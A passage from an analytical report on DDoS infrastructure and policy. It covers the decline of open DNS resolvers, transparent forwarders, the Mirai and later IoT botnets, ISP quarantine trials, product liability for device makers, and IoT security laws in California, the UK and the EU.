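Resolvers were probably harder to fix because of who owned them. About 41% of the time servers that the researchers examined ran Cisco's operating system, which is common on business equipment with a fixed address. After a week, 94% of the time servers were still at the same address, compared with 47% of the resolvers. A provider that receives a notice about a home router has to work out which customer had that address at the time, and the customer may not know how to change the setting. A time server also kept working after monlist was disabled,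 whereas about 62% of open resolvers in the 2015 study had real users, so whoever closed one had to keep serving them while shutting out everyone else.

### Testing the explanations for the decline

The number of open resolvers started to fall in 2014. Kührer and colleagues counted 26.8 million at the end of January and 17.8 million 13 months later. Four explanations seem plausible: providers blocked the traffic centrally, people replaced or updated their routers, operators learned from outside scans what to fix, and owners got tired of carrying attack traffic.

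The most direct evidence is for central action by internet providers. The number of open resolvers on one Argentine provider's network fell from 737,424 to fewer than 17,000, and on a South Korean provider's from 434,567 to 22. Together they account for about 13% of the worldwide fall. Hundreds of thousands of households are unlikely to have changed their settings independently, so the providers probably either blocked outside queries to their customers or updated the routers remotely. The researchers did not establish which.

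Some networks that appeared to have closed their open resolvers had only blocked the scanner that was counting them. Kührer and colleagues found 28 networks that each went from more than 1,000 open resolvers to none. In 21 of them, a second scanner at another address still found open resolvers. Of the other seven, five seemed to have started filtering DNS traffic and two seemed to have shut their resolvers down. But across the whole internet, the second scanner found only about 145,000 resolvers that the first had missed, too few to explain the fall at either of the two large providers.

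One network operator told the NANOG (2020) mailing list that all the resolvers researchers had found on its network belonged to customers, and asked why the provider should install firewalls when customers could update their software. The operator planned to filter some forged traffic, but said this was "not very high on my long list of stuff to do".

The evidence for router replacement is indirect. Kührer and colleagues assumed that software updates had closed some of the resolvers, because so many were on home broadband networks. That assumption is reasonable, and gradual replacement of old equipment would fit a decline that has lasted 12 years. But they did not measure how many resolvers disappeared this way, and their detailed figures cover only the first 13 months.

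Some experimental evidence on outside scanning comes from a related problem, DNS servers that let anyone alter their records. Çetin (2023), in *Cybercrime*, summarises a test in which every group that received notices about the flaw fixed more servers than the control group did, though most of the servers stayed vulnerable. Showing recipients a demonstration of the flaw made no difference. Cetin, Ganan and colleagues (2019), in *Tell me you fixed it*, describe "disappointing remediation rates" in other large notification campaigns. Notices work, but a modest effect on each recipient would not by itself remove more than nine-tenths of the world's open resolvers.

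Most scans, including Shadowserver's, miss transparent forwarders, which are devices that pass on a DNS query without replacing the sender's address with their own. The resolver therefore replies directly to the sender, and a scanner that accepts replies only from the address it queried will miss the forwarder. The number of transparent forwarders stayed about the same while the number of other open DNS devices fell steadily, as one would expect if being visible to scanners leads to repairs.

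Koch and colleagues then told operators about the forwarders, which most of the operators had never heard of, and report that operators removed 280,000 as a result. The total fell from 620,000 to 530,000 in 2024. But according to the APNIC article on the same research, the number has stayed level over five years, so new forwarders may have replaced many of those removed.

The persistence of transparent forwarders also fits the idea that owners close resolvers because attacks burden them. Koch and colleagues tested a small router in the lab. As an ordinary forwarder, it had to carry the long replies and reached its limit at about 50 megabits per second of attack traffic, which a household would notice. As a transparent forwarder, the same router carried only the short queries, so its owner would have had much less reason to complain. But transparent forwarders are also harder to detect, so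 we can't tell from their persistence whether detection or the burden on owners matters more. There is also no direct evidence that owners who suffered slow connections went on to close their resolvers.

### What the remaining devices can do

In the same laboratory test, transparent forwarding benefited the router's owner but not the victim. The victim received about 320 megabits per second, more than six times as much as when the router worked as an ordinary forwarder, because the long replies came straight from a resolver with a much better connection. Outside the laboratory, about three-quarters of transparent forwarders send their queries to Google or Cloudflare.

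These companies limit how many replies they send to any one address. But each runs its resolver at many sites around the world, and in tests by Koch and colleagues, the limits applied to each site separately. The researchers sent queries from a single machine through ten forwarders in different countries and received nearly 25,000 replies a second from Google. A machine in Germany that queried Google directly received about 1,700 a second. Without forwarders, an attacker would therefore have needed about 14 machines in different regions to receive replies at the same rate.

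For the public resolvers Cloudflare and OpenDNS, the advantage was 4 to 8 times. These figures measure how much equipment an attacker saves, not how much larger each attack becomes. The figure of 14 assumes that the limit measured in Germany applies everywhere; with the higher limit measured in Brazil, it would be about 11. One large provider told the researchers that it also has a worldwide limit, which they could not test without risking harm.

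Forwarders also expose resolvers that operators thought they had protected. Some networks block outside DNS queries at the border but let their resolvers answer any query that arrives from inside. A transparent forwarder inside the network relays the attacker's query past the firewall. Koch and colleagues found between 25,000 and 30,000 of these shielded resolvers in late 2024, more than half of them in three networks. About 2,800 had no apparent limit on how fast they replied.

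The researchers calculate that those 2,800 could produce at least 180 gigabits per second, more than half the size of the Spamhaus attack. This minimum may be too high, because it assumes that each one sends replies 40 times as long as the query. Only 24% of all the shielded resolvers they tested supported the signed records that help make replies long.

Even without forwarders, a falling count would overstate the fall in harm. In *Practical Solutions for Amplification Attacks*, a talk to network operators, Google engineer Damian Menscher argued that cleaning up reflecting servers requires too many participants and that even a 99.9% success rate would be a failure. Closing 99.9% of 25 million resolvers would leave 25,000, far more than most attacks use.

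Attackers also prefer servers that stay at the same address, so the home routers that change address every few days were probably the least useful to them. Koch and colleagues cite an estimate that removing the most powerful 20% of open resolvers could reduce the potential for attacks by up to 80%, in which case removing the weakest 80% would achieve rather little.

The 2014 clean-up of time servers did not end attacks through them, which is a warning for open DNS resolvers. Kristoff (2025), writing for the security company Netscout, reported more than 45,000 alerts involving time servers in part of 2025, though these were a small share of all attacks.

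Xu, Cai and colleagues, in *DaLens*, expect that reflection may become less important as more DNS traffic moves to connections that verify the sender. But they also found that attackers could make many public resolvers bombard DNS servers with queries. With a moderate version of this technique, more than 10% of the resolvers that do their own look-ups sent over 100 queries in response to a single request. Researchers had already disclosed the flaws involved.

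### Why resolvers did better than filters

Open resolvers are much easier to trace to the responsible network than missing filters. The replies that flood a victim carry the resolvers' real addresses, so the victim can complain to the right networks. A scanner can also find these resolvers before an attack. Operators can receive a list of their open resolvers' addresses from Shadowserver, but they may never learn that their networks are missing filters.

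The work is also less risky than ingress filtering, where a mistake can cut off customers. Few households need to answer DNS queries from strangers, so a provider can block those queries for all its home customers and expect few complaints. Customers whose routers had been carrying attack traffic should also see their connections improve.

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers measure progress. They count open resolvers individually, so the Argentine provider's clean-up registered as a fall of 720,000 even though thousands of its resolvers stayed open. Filtering is usually judged by network, and one gap fails the whole network, so by that measure the provider would have made no progress.

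The two problems also overlap in the devices that remain. A transparent forwarder can relay queries to an outside resolver such as Google's only if its own network lets forged traffic out, so Koch and colleagues recommend ingress filtering as a remedy.

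## IoT botnets: cheap devices, costs borne by others

An attacker who controls enough machines doesn't need forged addresses or open resolvers, because the machines can send the flood themselves. In 2016 a botnet called Mirai did this with security cameras, video recorders and home routers. An IoT (internet of things) botnet like Mirai is a group of connected devices hijacked to work together without their owners' knowledge. Antonakakis, April and colleagues found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that only 2.8% of Mirai's attacks relied on amplification, compared with 74% of those from commercial attack services. The controls in the last two sections would probably have done little against Mirai's other attacks.

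### Factory passwords

The Mirai malware spread by finding devices that accepted remote connections and trying to log in with a list of 62 username and password pairs, many of them factory defaults that nobody had changed. Each infected device then helped find more. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, settled at between 200,000 and 300,000, and later peaked at about 600,000. Restarting a device removed the malware but didn't change the password, so the device could be infected again.

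Two of the three people behind Mirai ran a company that sold protection to operators of Minecraft servers. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, they attacked servers to sell the servers' owners a defence. All three later pleaded guilty, but by then they had published the code and other criminals had copied it.

On 21 September 2016, attackers used the Mirai botnet to flood the website of cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, about twice the size of the Spamhaus attack three years earlier. A month later, attackers used Mirai against Dyn, which answered DNS queries for other companies, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming services, because the attacked addresses were all linked to Sony's PlayStation network. If so, most of the people who lost service that day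 had no connection to the device owners or the intended target.

### What the owners lost

*rIoT*, a study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that the Krebs attack cost the owners of the devices involved a total of $323,973.75. That came to $13.50 for each of 24,000 devices (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018).

The total is less exact than it looks. The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018) reports that the researchers bought several devices but could install Mirai on only two, a Samsung camera and a Dreambox video recorder. When infected, the recorder used less than 1% more electricity, and the camera used at least 13% more when connected by cable. The security company LIFARS (2018) lists the study's other inputs as 77 hours of attack, just over $4,000 an hour for bandwidth and $0.42 an hour for power. These figures match the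 total only if the $0.42 covers the whole botnet, which means electricity cost each owner about a tenth of a cent. The rest of the total is an estimate of what the extra traffic was worth.

Most owners probably never paid the $13.50. The researchers told Krebs that the cost might not appear on a customer's bill, especially without a monthly data limit, but that internet providers had to carry the traffic and would eventually pass on the expense. Krebs thought the estimate was on the high side. The number of devices is also uncertain, because it came from one of Mirai's creators. Google, which took over the site's defence, recorded about 159,000 addresses in a one-minute attack four days later. If that many devices had shared the same total cost, each owner's share would have been about $2.

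The attacker paid a few hundred dollars to rent the devices. Akamai had been protecting Krebs's site for free but stopped because the attack was affecting its paying customers. It later estimated that continuing would have cost millions of dollars. The site was offline for nearly four days before Google began protecting it, also for free. Two companies that owed Krebs nothing bore much of the cost of defending his site. A victim without such help would have had to pay for protection or stay offline.

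Suppose the defence would have cost $2 million, or about $83 for each of the 24,000 devices, and that a more secure camera costs $20 more. A buyer who knew that the cheaper camera would join the attack would avoid only $13.50 of their own losses by choosing the more secure one. To justify the higher price, the buyer would also need to expect about an 8% chance of having to pay the $83 for outsiders' losses, or 24% if the buyer's own loss is really zero. In practice, the owners' chance of having to pay was close to zero, because they did not know about the attack and the victim did not know who they were.

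This calculation also overstates the individual buyer's contribution, because it assumes that each secure camera makes the attack a little smaller. Mirai had around 250,000 devices for much of the period. If 24,000 were enough to force the site offline, the attacker could still have done it after owners had secured nine-tenths of the botnet. Someone had to fix hundreds of thousands of devices, and only the makers and the internet providers could do that.

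### Why the makers did nothing

*rIoT* notes that a shared factory password makes a device easier to set up and troubleshoot. Customers notice that convenience but can't see how secure the software is, so they choose on price. Schneier said that makers of cheap devices earn too little on each one to pay for security teams like those at Apple or Microsoft, and that by the time an attack happens they are selling a newer model. He also claimed that the only way to update a home router was to replace it. Readers objected that many routers accept updates, though one said his had received none in six years.

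Some device makers may not know what software is in the products they sell. A chip company often supplies a software kit with its chips, and the device maker adds its own features and brand. In July 2026, Censys found more than 500,000 machines still running Boa, a small web server that its developers abandoned in 2005 and that often reaches products through these kits. The chip company has already made its sale, the device maker may assume that somebody else has checked the software, and the owner usually can't replace just one part of the software.

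In November 2016 a version of Mirai attacked routers run by the German provider Deutsche Telekom and cut off more than 900,000 of its customers. Antonakakis and colleagues report that the company fixed the routers fairly quickly through its automatic updates. Many camera makers had no such way to reach their devices, but Deutsche Telekom also had a strong incentive to hurry because its own customers had lost service.

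### Quarantining infected customers

An internet provider can match an IP address to a customer, so it is well placed to get infected devices cleaned up. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) found in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* that almost 88% of the Mirai-infected addresses they observed were on consumer broadband networks. They then ran a randomised trial with a European provider that had several million customers.

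Between November 2017 and April 2018, researchers randomly assigned 123 of an internet provider's customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, limiting them to 41 approved websites and showing them a page on how to clean up their devices. These customers could restore their own connection by filling in a form that said what they had done. The second group got the same advice by email only, and the third heard nothing for 14 days. The researchers counted a device as clean if signs of infection had stopped by the end of the 14 days and did not return in the next 21.

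| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Email made no detectable difference. Only half of the 16 email recipients the researchers interviewed remembered getting the message, whereas everyone they interviewed from the quarantined group did. Quarantine did work, but its effect was smaller than the 92% suggests, since three-quarters of the customers who heard nothing were also clean within two weeks. Among 40 quarantined customers, that is about seven more clean devices than if the provider had done nothing. The groups were small, and the difference between quarantine and no notice was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.036).

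Many devices lost the infection because someone switched them off. This fix should have been temporary, because most of the vulnerable devices that Çetin and colleagues restarted in their laboratory caught Mirai again within an hour. Yet only five of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial showed signs of infection in the following five months, and the researchers could not explain why. Around a third of quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does not remove malware from a camera, but about 40% disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who got only an email. The researchers expected clean-up rates to fall once attackers learned to make malware that survives a restart.

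The provider paid for the quarantine system and its staff. More than half of the quarantined customers in the trial contacted the help desk, or about three callers for each extra device cleaned, while only three of the 40 email recipients did. Quarantine also burdened customers, and 18 of the 97 in the earlier group said they could not work during it. Five of the 97 threatened to cancel their contracts, and replacing a lost customer is expensive in a market where nearly everyone already has broadband. The device makers and the people whom the devices would have attacked contributed nothing.

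The provider never quarantined business customers or customers of its cheaper brand, which suggests a limit to what it was willing to do at its own expense. Only 58% of infected business customers were clean after two weeks, perhaps because businesses rarely switch their equipment off. Çetin and colleagues say that few providers have quarantine systems, and suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable. In a later presentation, *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, Noroozian says that quarantining "works but is costly". He also notes that many of the hijacked devices are the providers' own routers, which gives providers more reason to act than when the device is a customer's camera.

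### Suing the maker

Charging the maker would put the cost on the company that chose the password, but there is no sign that Krebs or Dyn recovered anything from the makers of the devices used to attack them. Butler (2017), then a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued in *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* that American courts could allow such claims. Butler had a good starting point, because courts almost unanimously let bystanders recover when a defective product foreseeably injures them, but software cases had rarely got that far.

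The first obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which courts generally refuse to award damages for purely financial loss caused by accident. A shopkeeper whose shop is damaged in a fire started by a faulty camera can claim for the damage and for the trade lost as a result. But if the camera helps to knock the shop's website offline for a day, the shopkeeper has lost only sales and will probably recover nothing.

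Courts give two reasons for the rule. Financial losses can spread without any obvious limit, and people can usually decide by contract who will bear them. Butler correctly replies that the second reason does not apply to a bystander, who has no contract with the camera's maker. But the first reason fully applies to an attack like the one on Dyn. When PayPal is unavailable, a merchant loses sales, the merchant's supplier loses orders, and a court that compensated one of them would have to justify refusing others who lost money.

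Butler also argues that these attacks do damage property. He cites a survey by Incapsula, a company that sells protection against them, in which more than half of the firms had to replace hardware or software after an attack. Half also found malware on their networks. A flood of traffic does not install malware, so some of those firms had probably also suffered a break-in. When an attack is only a flood of traffic, the main losses are downtime and the cost of defence, which are the hardest to recover under the rule. Butler accepts that lost productivity and lost customer trust would not count without some damage to property.

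A victim would also have to show that the device was defective. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable risk. A camera with a well-known factory password would probably count as defective under that test, since a different password costs almost nothing. It is harder to hold makers liable for flaws discovered after the sale, because courts traditionally judge a product as it was when the maker sold it. More than half of American states require makers to warn customers about dangers they discover later. Butler points out that a warning does little good here, because the owner can ignore it without being harmed. He proposes a duty to fix the software instead, although makers of cheap devices often have no way to do this.

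The maker can also blame the criminal who broke into thousands of cameras and used them to attack a stranger. A court may decide that the crime relieves the maker of responsibility for the harm. (If an AI agent breaks into a system on its own, there may be no criminal to blame.) The usual test is whether the maker could reasonably have foreseen the crime, and Butler cites years of public warnings about insecure devices. He also relies on *Weirum v. RKO General*, in which a California radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to reach him caused a crash, and the court held the station jointly liable. Butler's foreseeability argument is strong, because by late 2016 no camera maker could have called such attacks a surprise. The radio case helps him less, because the station encouraged listeners to hurry,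 whereas a camera maker that sells insecure devices doesn't encourage anyone to hack them.

Even a victim who won all these arguments would need to know whom to sue. Antonakakis and colleagues could identify the type or maker of a device from only 31.5% of the responses they collected. Çetin and colleagues, with a provider's help, could identify the type of only 36% of devices. Any maker could also argue that the attack would have succeeded without its products. A court could instead divide the damages by share of devices, so that a maker with 5% of the devices paid $100,000 of a $2 million loss. This could be practical because the design decisions of a handful of companies largely determined which devices Mirai infected, but the victim would still have to prove each company's share.

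Many of those companies were also abroad. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of infections, while half of the targets were in the United States. If an American court ordered a foreign maker to pay, the maker might have no assets in the United States to seize.

### The case against D-Link

A government agency can avoid some of these problems because it can sue without having been harmed itself. In January 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission sued D-Link, a Taiwanese maker of routers and cameras, and its American subsidiary. It accused them of advertising their products as secure despite well-known flaws, including fixed passwords in camera software. The complaint was mainly about the risk to the private information and camera pictures of D-Link's own customers, rather than the risk of hijacked devices attacking other people.

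That September the judge dismissed the claim that D-Link's weak security was in itself unfair to consumers, because the agency had not identified anyone who had suffered actual harm. Claims about misleading advertising went ahead. D-Link's American subsidiary settled the case in July 2019. It paid no fine but agreed to run a software security programme and have independent assessors check it every two years for a decade.

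This result gives third parties some protection, since a router that is harder to hijack is less likely to be used in an attack, but no botnet victim received any money. The claims that survived also depended on what D-Link had told its customers, so the agency would have had a much weaker case against a maker that promised nothing about security.

### Should makers be liable anyway?

The best argument for liability is that the maker can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It can decide once, at the factory, to give each camera its own password. Otherwise, someone has to persuade hundreds of thousands of owners to change a setting on a device that seems to work well. Liability would also give makers a reason to buy insurance and include the premium in the price, so buyers of risky cameras would pay for some of the risk.

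The main objection to liability is that it would fall on the wrong companies. A well-known brand with offices in the United States would pay, while an obscure foreign maker would ignore the judgment or close down and reopen under another name. If customers then switched to the obscure maker's cheaper cameras, security could get worse. Schneier, who favours liability, concedes that it would be a domestic answer to an international problem. Legislators had also told Butler's side of the debate that new duties might hold back innovation, but that objection is weak when the duty is as simple as changing a password.

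Product liability law partly solves the problem of foreign makers, because it also covers companies that sell or distribute a defective product. A retailer or importer with money and a local address could therefore be liable for a camera from an untraceable factory, and would have a reason to stop stocking it. That still wouldn't help an American victim attacked through cameras sold in Brazil or Vietnam, unless makers found it simpler to ship the same improved design everywhere. The economic loss rule would also still apply. Governments have since begun regulating what makers may sell, which doesn't require a victim to sue.

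### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Mirai's successors use the same kinds of device on a much larger scale. Aisuru, which researchers first identified in 2024, descends from Mirai but also exploits newly discovered flaws in routers and video recorders. *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Aisuru used more than 500,000 devices and accounted for about a third of the attack traffic on Arelion's long-distance network. The largest attack on that network reached 6.1 terabits per second. Cloudflare reported a 31.4-terabit-per-second attack in late 2025, about 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs.

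Kimwolf, a related botnet that appeared in October 2025, infects Android devices. It reaches them through residential proxy networks, which relay other people's traffic through home internet connections, so it can attack devices that are not directly exposed to the internet. Changing the password would not have helped some buyers of TV boxes infected with BadBox 2.0, because the malware was already installed when the boxes arrived. Google sued BadBox 2.0's operators in July 2025 and said they had infected more than 10 million devices.

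On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had taken down the control servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf and other botnets. Two months later the FBI announced the arrest of a Canadian man on charges of running Kimwolf. Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's reported control servers were still active after the takedown, but within four months the number of reported servers had more than doubled from its level before the operation. Volunteers submit these reports, so part of the increase may come from people looking harder.

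Kimwolf broke up into more than 20 competing botnets. Censys cites figures from Nokia, which took part in the takedown, that put the number of devices available for attacks each day at between 8 and 9 million, up from about 1 million. Nokia also says that the record-breaking attacks became less frequent, so the takedown may have reduced the worst harm without reducing the number of hijacked devices. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reports StormWall's claim that the takedown brought no improvement in Russia. But both Nokia and StormWall sell protection against these attacks.

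It is also unclear whether the overall number of attacks rose or fell after March. *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in September that police action had had an effect and that attacks might be getting fewer but more intense. *Hackers Launch Over 18 Million DDoS Attacks in Three Months, Cloudflare Reports* (Divya, 2026) gives Cloudflare's count for the third quarter as 18.2 million. *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Netscout recorded about half as many in the first half of the year. The two figures can't be compared to show a trend because each company counts only the attacks it can see and uses its own method.

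Taxpayers paid for the police work, and companies such as Nokia contributed their engineers' time. Potential victims pay for protection, which has to grow with the attacks. In July 2026 Netscout doubled the capacity of its protection service to 33 terabits per second (Kerner, 2026, *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets*), and its customers will presumably cover the cost. The takedown did not require makers to repair the devices they had sold. The number of Android devices exposing the service that Kimwolf exploits fell immediately after the takedown but returned within months to nearly its level of a year earlier.

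## Security laws for connected devices

When Mirai spread in 2016, few laws stopped a company from giving every camera it sold the same password. California banned this from January 2020. The UK's rules took effect in April 2024 and the EU's in August 2025, nearly nine years after the attack on Krebs. The EU's broadest law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will not apply in full until December 2027. All these laws make companies spend money on security before they sell a device, so no victim has to trace a hijacked camera or prove a loss in court.

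### Passwords first

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) requires manufacturers to give connected devices reasonable security features. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, the manufacturer can comply by giving each unit its own password or by requiring the owner to set a new login before first use.

The law is meant to protect the device and its data from access that the consumer has not authorised. It does not mention the people whom a hijacked device might be used to attack. Those people benefit only because a password that keeps out a spy also keeps out a botnet. They also cannot sue under the law, which leaves enforcement to the state attorney general and local government lawyers. A company that only buys finished cameras and puts its brand on them does not count as the manufacturer, so the only company responsible may be a factory abroad.

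The UK started with voluntary measures. The government published a code of practice with 13 guidelines in March 2018, according to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey report from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT). ETSI, a European standards organisation, issued a technical specification in February 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Its 13 baseline requirements mirror the code and were also voluntary for makers.

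The government also considered a security label but dropped the idea. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The UK PSTI Act comes into effect* reports that many manufacturers told the government they would rather be regulated than compete on security. This makes sense when customers choose on price, because a law makes a manufacturer's rivals pay for security too.

Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and the rules took effect 16 months later. They turn three of the 13 guidelines into law. The UK Government's *Regulations*, a guide for businesses, lists them as a ban on shared default and easily guessed passwords, a published contact for reporting flaws, and a published minimum period for security updates. The law doesn't set a length for that period, so a maker can comply by stating a short one. Unlike California's law,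 the UK's covers importers, retailers and companies that put their brand on somebody else's product.

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the UK's product regulator, can order a company to stop selling a product or recall it. OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024) gives the maximum penalty as £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus £20,000 for each day the breach continues after the deadline for payment. The money goes to the government rather than to anyone the device harmed. The threat of a fine could still change a maker's decision. If a maker would save £100,000 by keeping a shared password, a 1% chance of a £10 million fine would cancel the saving. With a more realistic fine of £1 million, the chance would have to be 10%.

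### The EU's duty not to harm the network

EU law goes further by requiring makers to protect people other than the owner. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2022) applied three requirements from an older directive on radio equipment to connected devices. The devices must protect personal data and privacy, support protection from fraud, and not harm the network or misuse its resources in a way that degrades service unacceptably.

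The network requirement has the widest scope of the three. An internet-connected device has to meet the privacy requirement only if it can process personal data, and the fraud requirement only if it can transfer money. The network requirement applies to all radio equipment, except medical devices, that can communicate over the internet, directly or through another device. It also applies to equipment covered by EU vehicle safety rules, which is exempt from the other two requirements.

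The regulation's preamble supports reading "network" to include more than the cables and routers that carry traffic, so the term could cover a website like Krebs's. Its examples include an attacker who floods the internet to keep a particular person from reaching a service, and it mentions costs to service providers and users as well as to network operators.

The radio rules do not cover a video recorder that connects only by cable, however easy it is to hijack. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) covers almost any product with digital elements, including software. It requires makers to minimise the harm a product does to the availability of services on other devices and networks, and to fix security flaws throughout a support period, which must generally last at least five years.

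### How a maker shows compliance

A maker can't prove that nobody will ever hijack its camera, so it shows that it designed the camera to an accepted standard. For the network duty in the radio rules, that standard is EN 18031-1. The UK Government's *Regulation (EU) 2022/30 factsheet* notes that using the standard is voluntary. But a maker that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat the device as compliant unless they have evidence that it isn't. The maker can then assess the device itself. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation officially approved to assess products.

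Under the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*, one exception to this presumption is a device that lets its owner go without a password. *EU Cybersecurity Harmonization (With Restrictions)*, by the testing firm IB-Lenhardt, advises makers to consult a notified body in such cases. The exception helps outsiders, because an owner who finds passwords a nuisance might otherwise leave a camera unprotected.

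A maker can satisfy the network duty without anyone measuring the traffic its devices send after sale. A camera that met the standard may have complied even if it later joined a botnet. The radio rules give the botnet's victims no compensation whether or not the camera complied, so they would have to rely on other law, such as EU product liability rules.

Unfinished standards also led the EU to postpone the radio rules from August 2024 to August 2025, according to the IoT Security Foundation's *European Union Radio Equipment Directive (EU RED) Executive Brief* (2025). The European Commission (2025) accepted the standards in January 2025, with restrictions, which gave makers about six months to use them before the rules applied.

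### The Cyber Resilience Act's dates

The main dates in the Cyber Resilience Act had not changed as of July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) gives 11 September 2026 for the reporting duties and 11 December 2027 for most others. In July the Commission drafted an amendment that would give the bodies writing the Act's standards two more months to meet their 2026 deadlines. Those deadlines are separate from the dates on which makers must comply, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026).

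Even a short delay in the standards could matter. Makers of home routers and security cameras, the kinds of device that Mirai hijacked, can assess their own products only if they fully apply approved standards or a recognised equivalent. Without either, they would all need outside assessors at about the same time.

Another amendment repeals the radio rules on the day the Act applies in full, so that makers don't face two sets of security requirements. According to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026), the Act covers all three radio requirements, so the network duty will continue under it. Authorities can still enforce the old rules against devices that makers put on the market between August 2025 and the changeover.

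The reporting duties require makers to notify authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The reports go to public cybersecurity teams, which can warn others. Much of the benefit goes to people with other devices and to potential victims.

Sorting the main requirements by beneficiary shows how few of them are mainly for outsiders:

| Requirement | Where it applies | Who mainly benefits |
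|---|---|---|
| No shared default password | California, UK, EU | Owners and outsiders |
| Contact for reporting flaws | UK, Cyber Resilience Act | Owners and outsiders, if the maker acts on reports |
| Stated period for updates | UK, Cyber Resilience Act | Owners, who can compare products |
| Fixes during the support period | Cyber Resilience Act | Owners and outsiders |
| Protection of personal data | California, EU | Owners and other people whose data the device holds |
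| Protection from payment fraud | EU radio rules | Owners and the people they pay |
| Limits on harm to networks and services | EU | Outsiders |
| Reports of flaws under attack | Cyber Resilience Act | Outsiders and owners of other devices |

Password rules have been easier to justify politically than limits on outgoing traffic would be, because legislators can present them as consumer protection.

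### Would buyers pay for a label?

The United States has chosen a voluntary national label, the Cyber Trust Mark. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for it in March 2024, and makers whose products meet its security criteria will be able to display it. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, January 2026) still listed the programme among upcoming measures.

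A label could help buyers who want a secure camera but can't tell which ones are secure. It does less to protect strangers, because buyers must care enough about them to pay more for a secure device. OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26* describes a study of ordinary product safety, which found that online marketplace shoppers put price, convenience and reviews first and usually treated safety as secondary. Many relied on reviews rather than safety marks. Those shoppers were thinking about dangers to themselves and their families, so they would probably pay even less to protect a website they had never visited.

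However, one label can cover protection for both owners and outsiders. Suppose a buyer would pay $5 more for a camera that strangers can't look through, and the necessary security costs the maker $2. Limiting the attack traffic the camera can send costs another $1, but the buyer would pay nothing more for that. If the label requires both, the maker can still spend $3 to earn $5, and outsiders are protected too. The maker would earn nothing extra from a label that certified only the traffic limit.

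The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2392* (2022) lets a maker meet the state's security requirement with a label that satisfies criteria from NIST, the US standards agency. This gives makers another reason to want a label, since it would reduce their legal risk even if shoppers ignored it. But makers of the cheapest and least secure cameras could still ignore a voluntary national scheme, and an attacker can build a botnet from their unlabeled cameras.

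### Compliance so far

DSIT's contractors surveyed device makers in the months before the UK law took effect. Of 33 makers, 17 already met the password rule for all their products, 19 had a contact for reporting flaws, and only nine published an update period. At least 85% expected to meet each requirement by the deadline. The researchers had identified 394 makers, and some declined to take part for fear of revealing that they did not comply, so those who answered were probably better prepared than most. A separate check of 70 companies' public information found a suitable contact for reporting flaws at only about a third of them.

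In the week the law took effect, SafeShark, a testing firm that also sells compliance services, found that 92 of 124 products failed to comply (Vigilance Security Magazine, *SafeShark exposes alarming non compliance rates in connected consumer devices*). Only a quarter of the product websites stated a support date, so that omission alone could account for nearly all the failures. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many products still had shared passwords.

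The best long-term figures are on whether device makers provide a contact for reporting security flaws. Panesar and colleagues found that 40.5% of consumer device makers did in 2025, up from 9.7% in 2018. Only 27.7% passed a stricter test, based on the UK law, that also requires makers to say when they will respond. The share passing that test more than doubled in 2024, when the law took effect, so the law probably helped.

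Shops provide a rough comparison between countries:

| Region | Popular devices from makers with a disclosure policy, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 86% |
| Europe | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 45% | 78% |

The UK leads, as expected given its law, but the biggest improvement was in the United States, which has no such national law. Makers may be adopting one policy for every country, in which case the UK law also helps people elsewhere. But some of the American improvement may come from leaving out obscure brands. The researchers looked at 29 brands at Walmart in 2024 but only the 15 most popular in 2025, and popular brands are more likely to have policies.

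A company can also publish a contact address without making its devices secure. Tefal's manuals still gave a link for reporting flaws in 2025, but the page no longer loaded. None of these surveys measured how many devices in people's homes still use a factory password or have joined a botnet. The growth of botnets such as Aisuru doesn't show whether the laws work, since botnets can use devices sold before the laws or in countries without them. A fairer test would compare infection rates among similar devices sold in the UK before and after April 2024.

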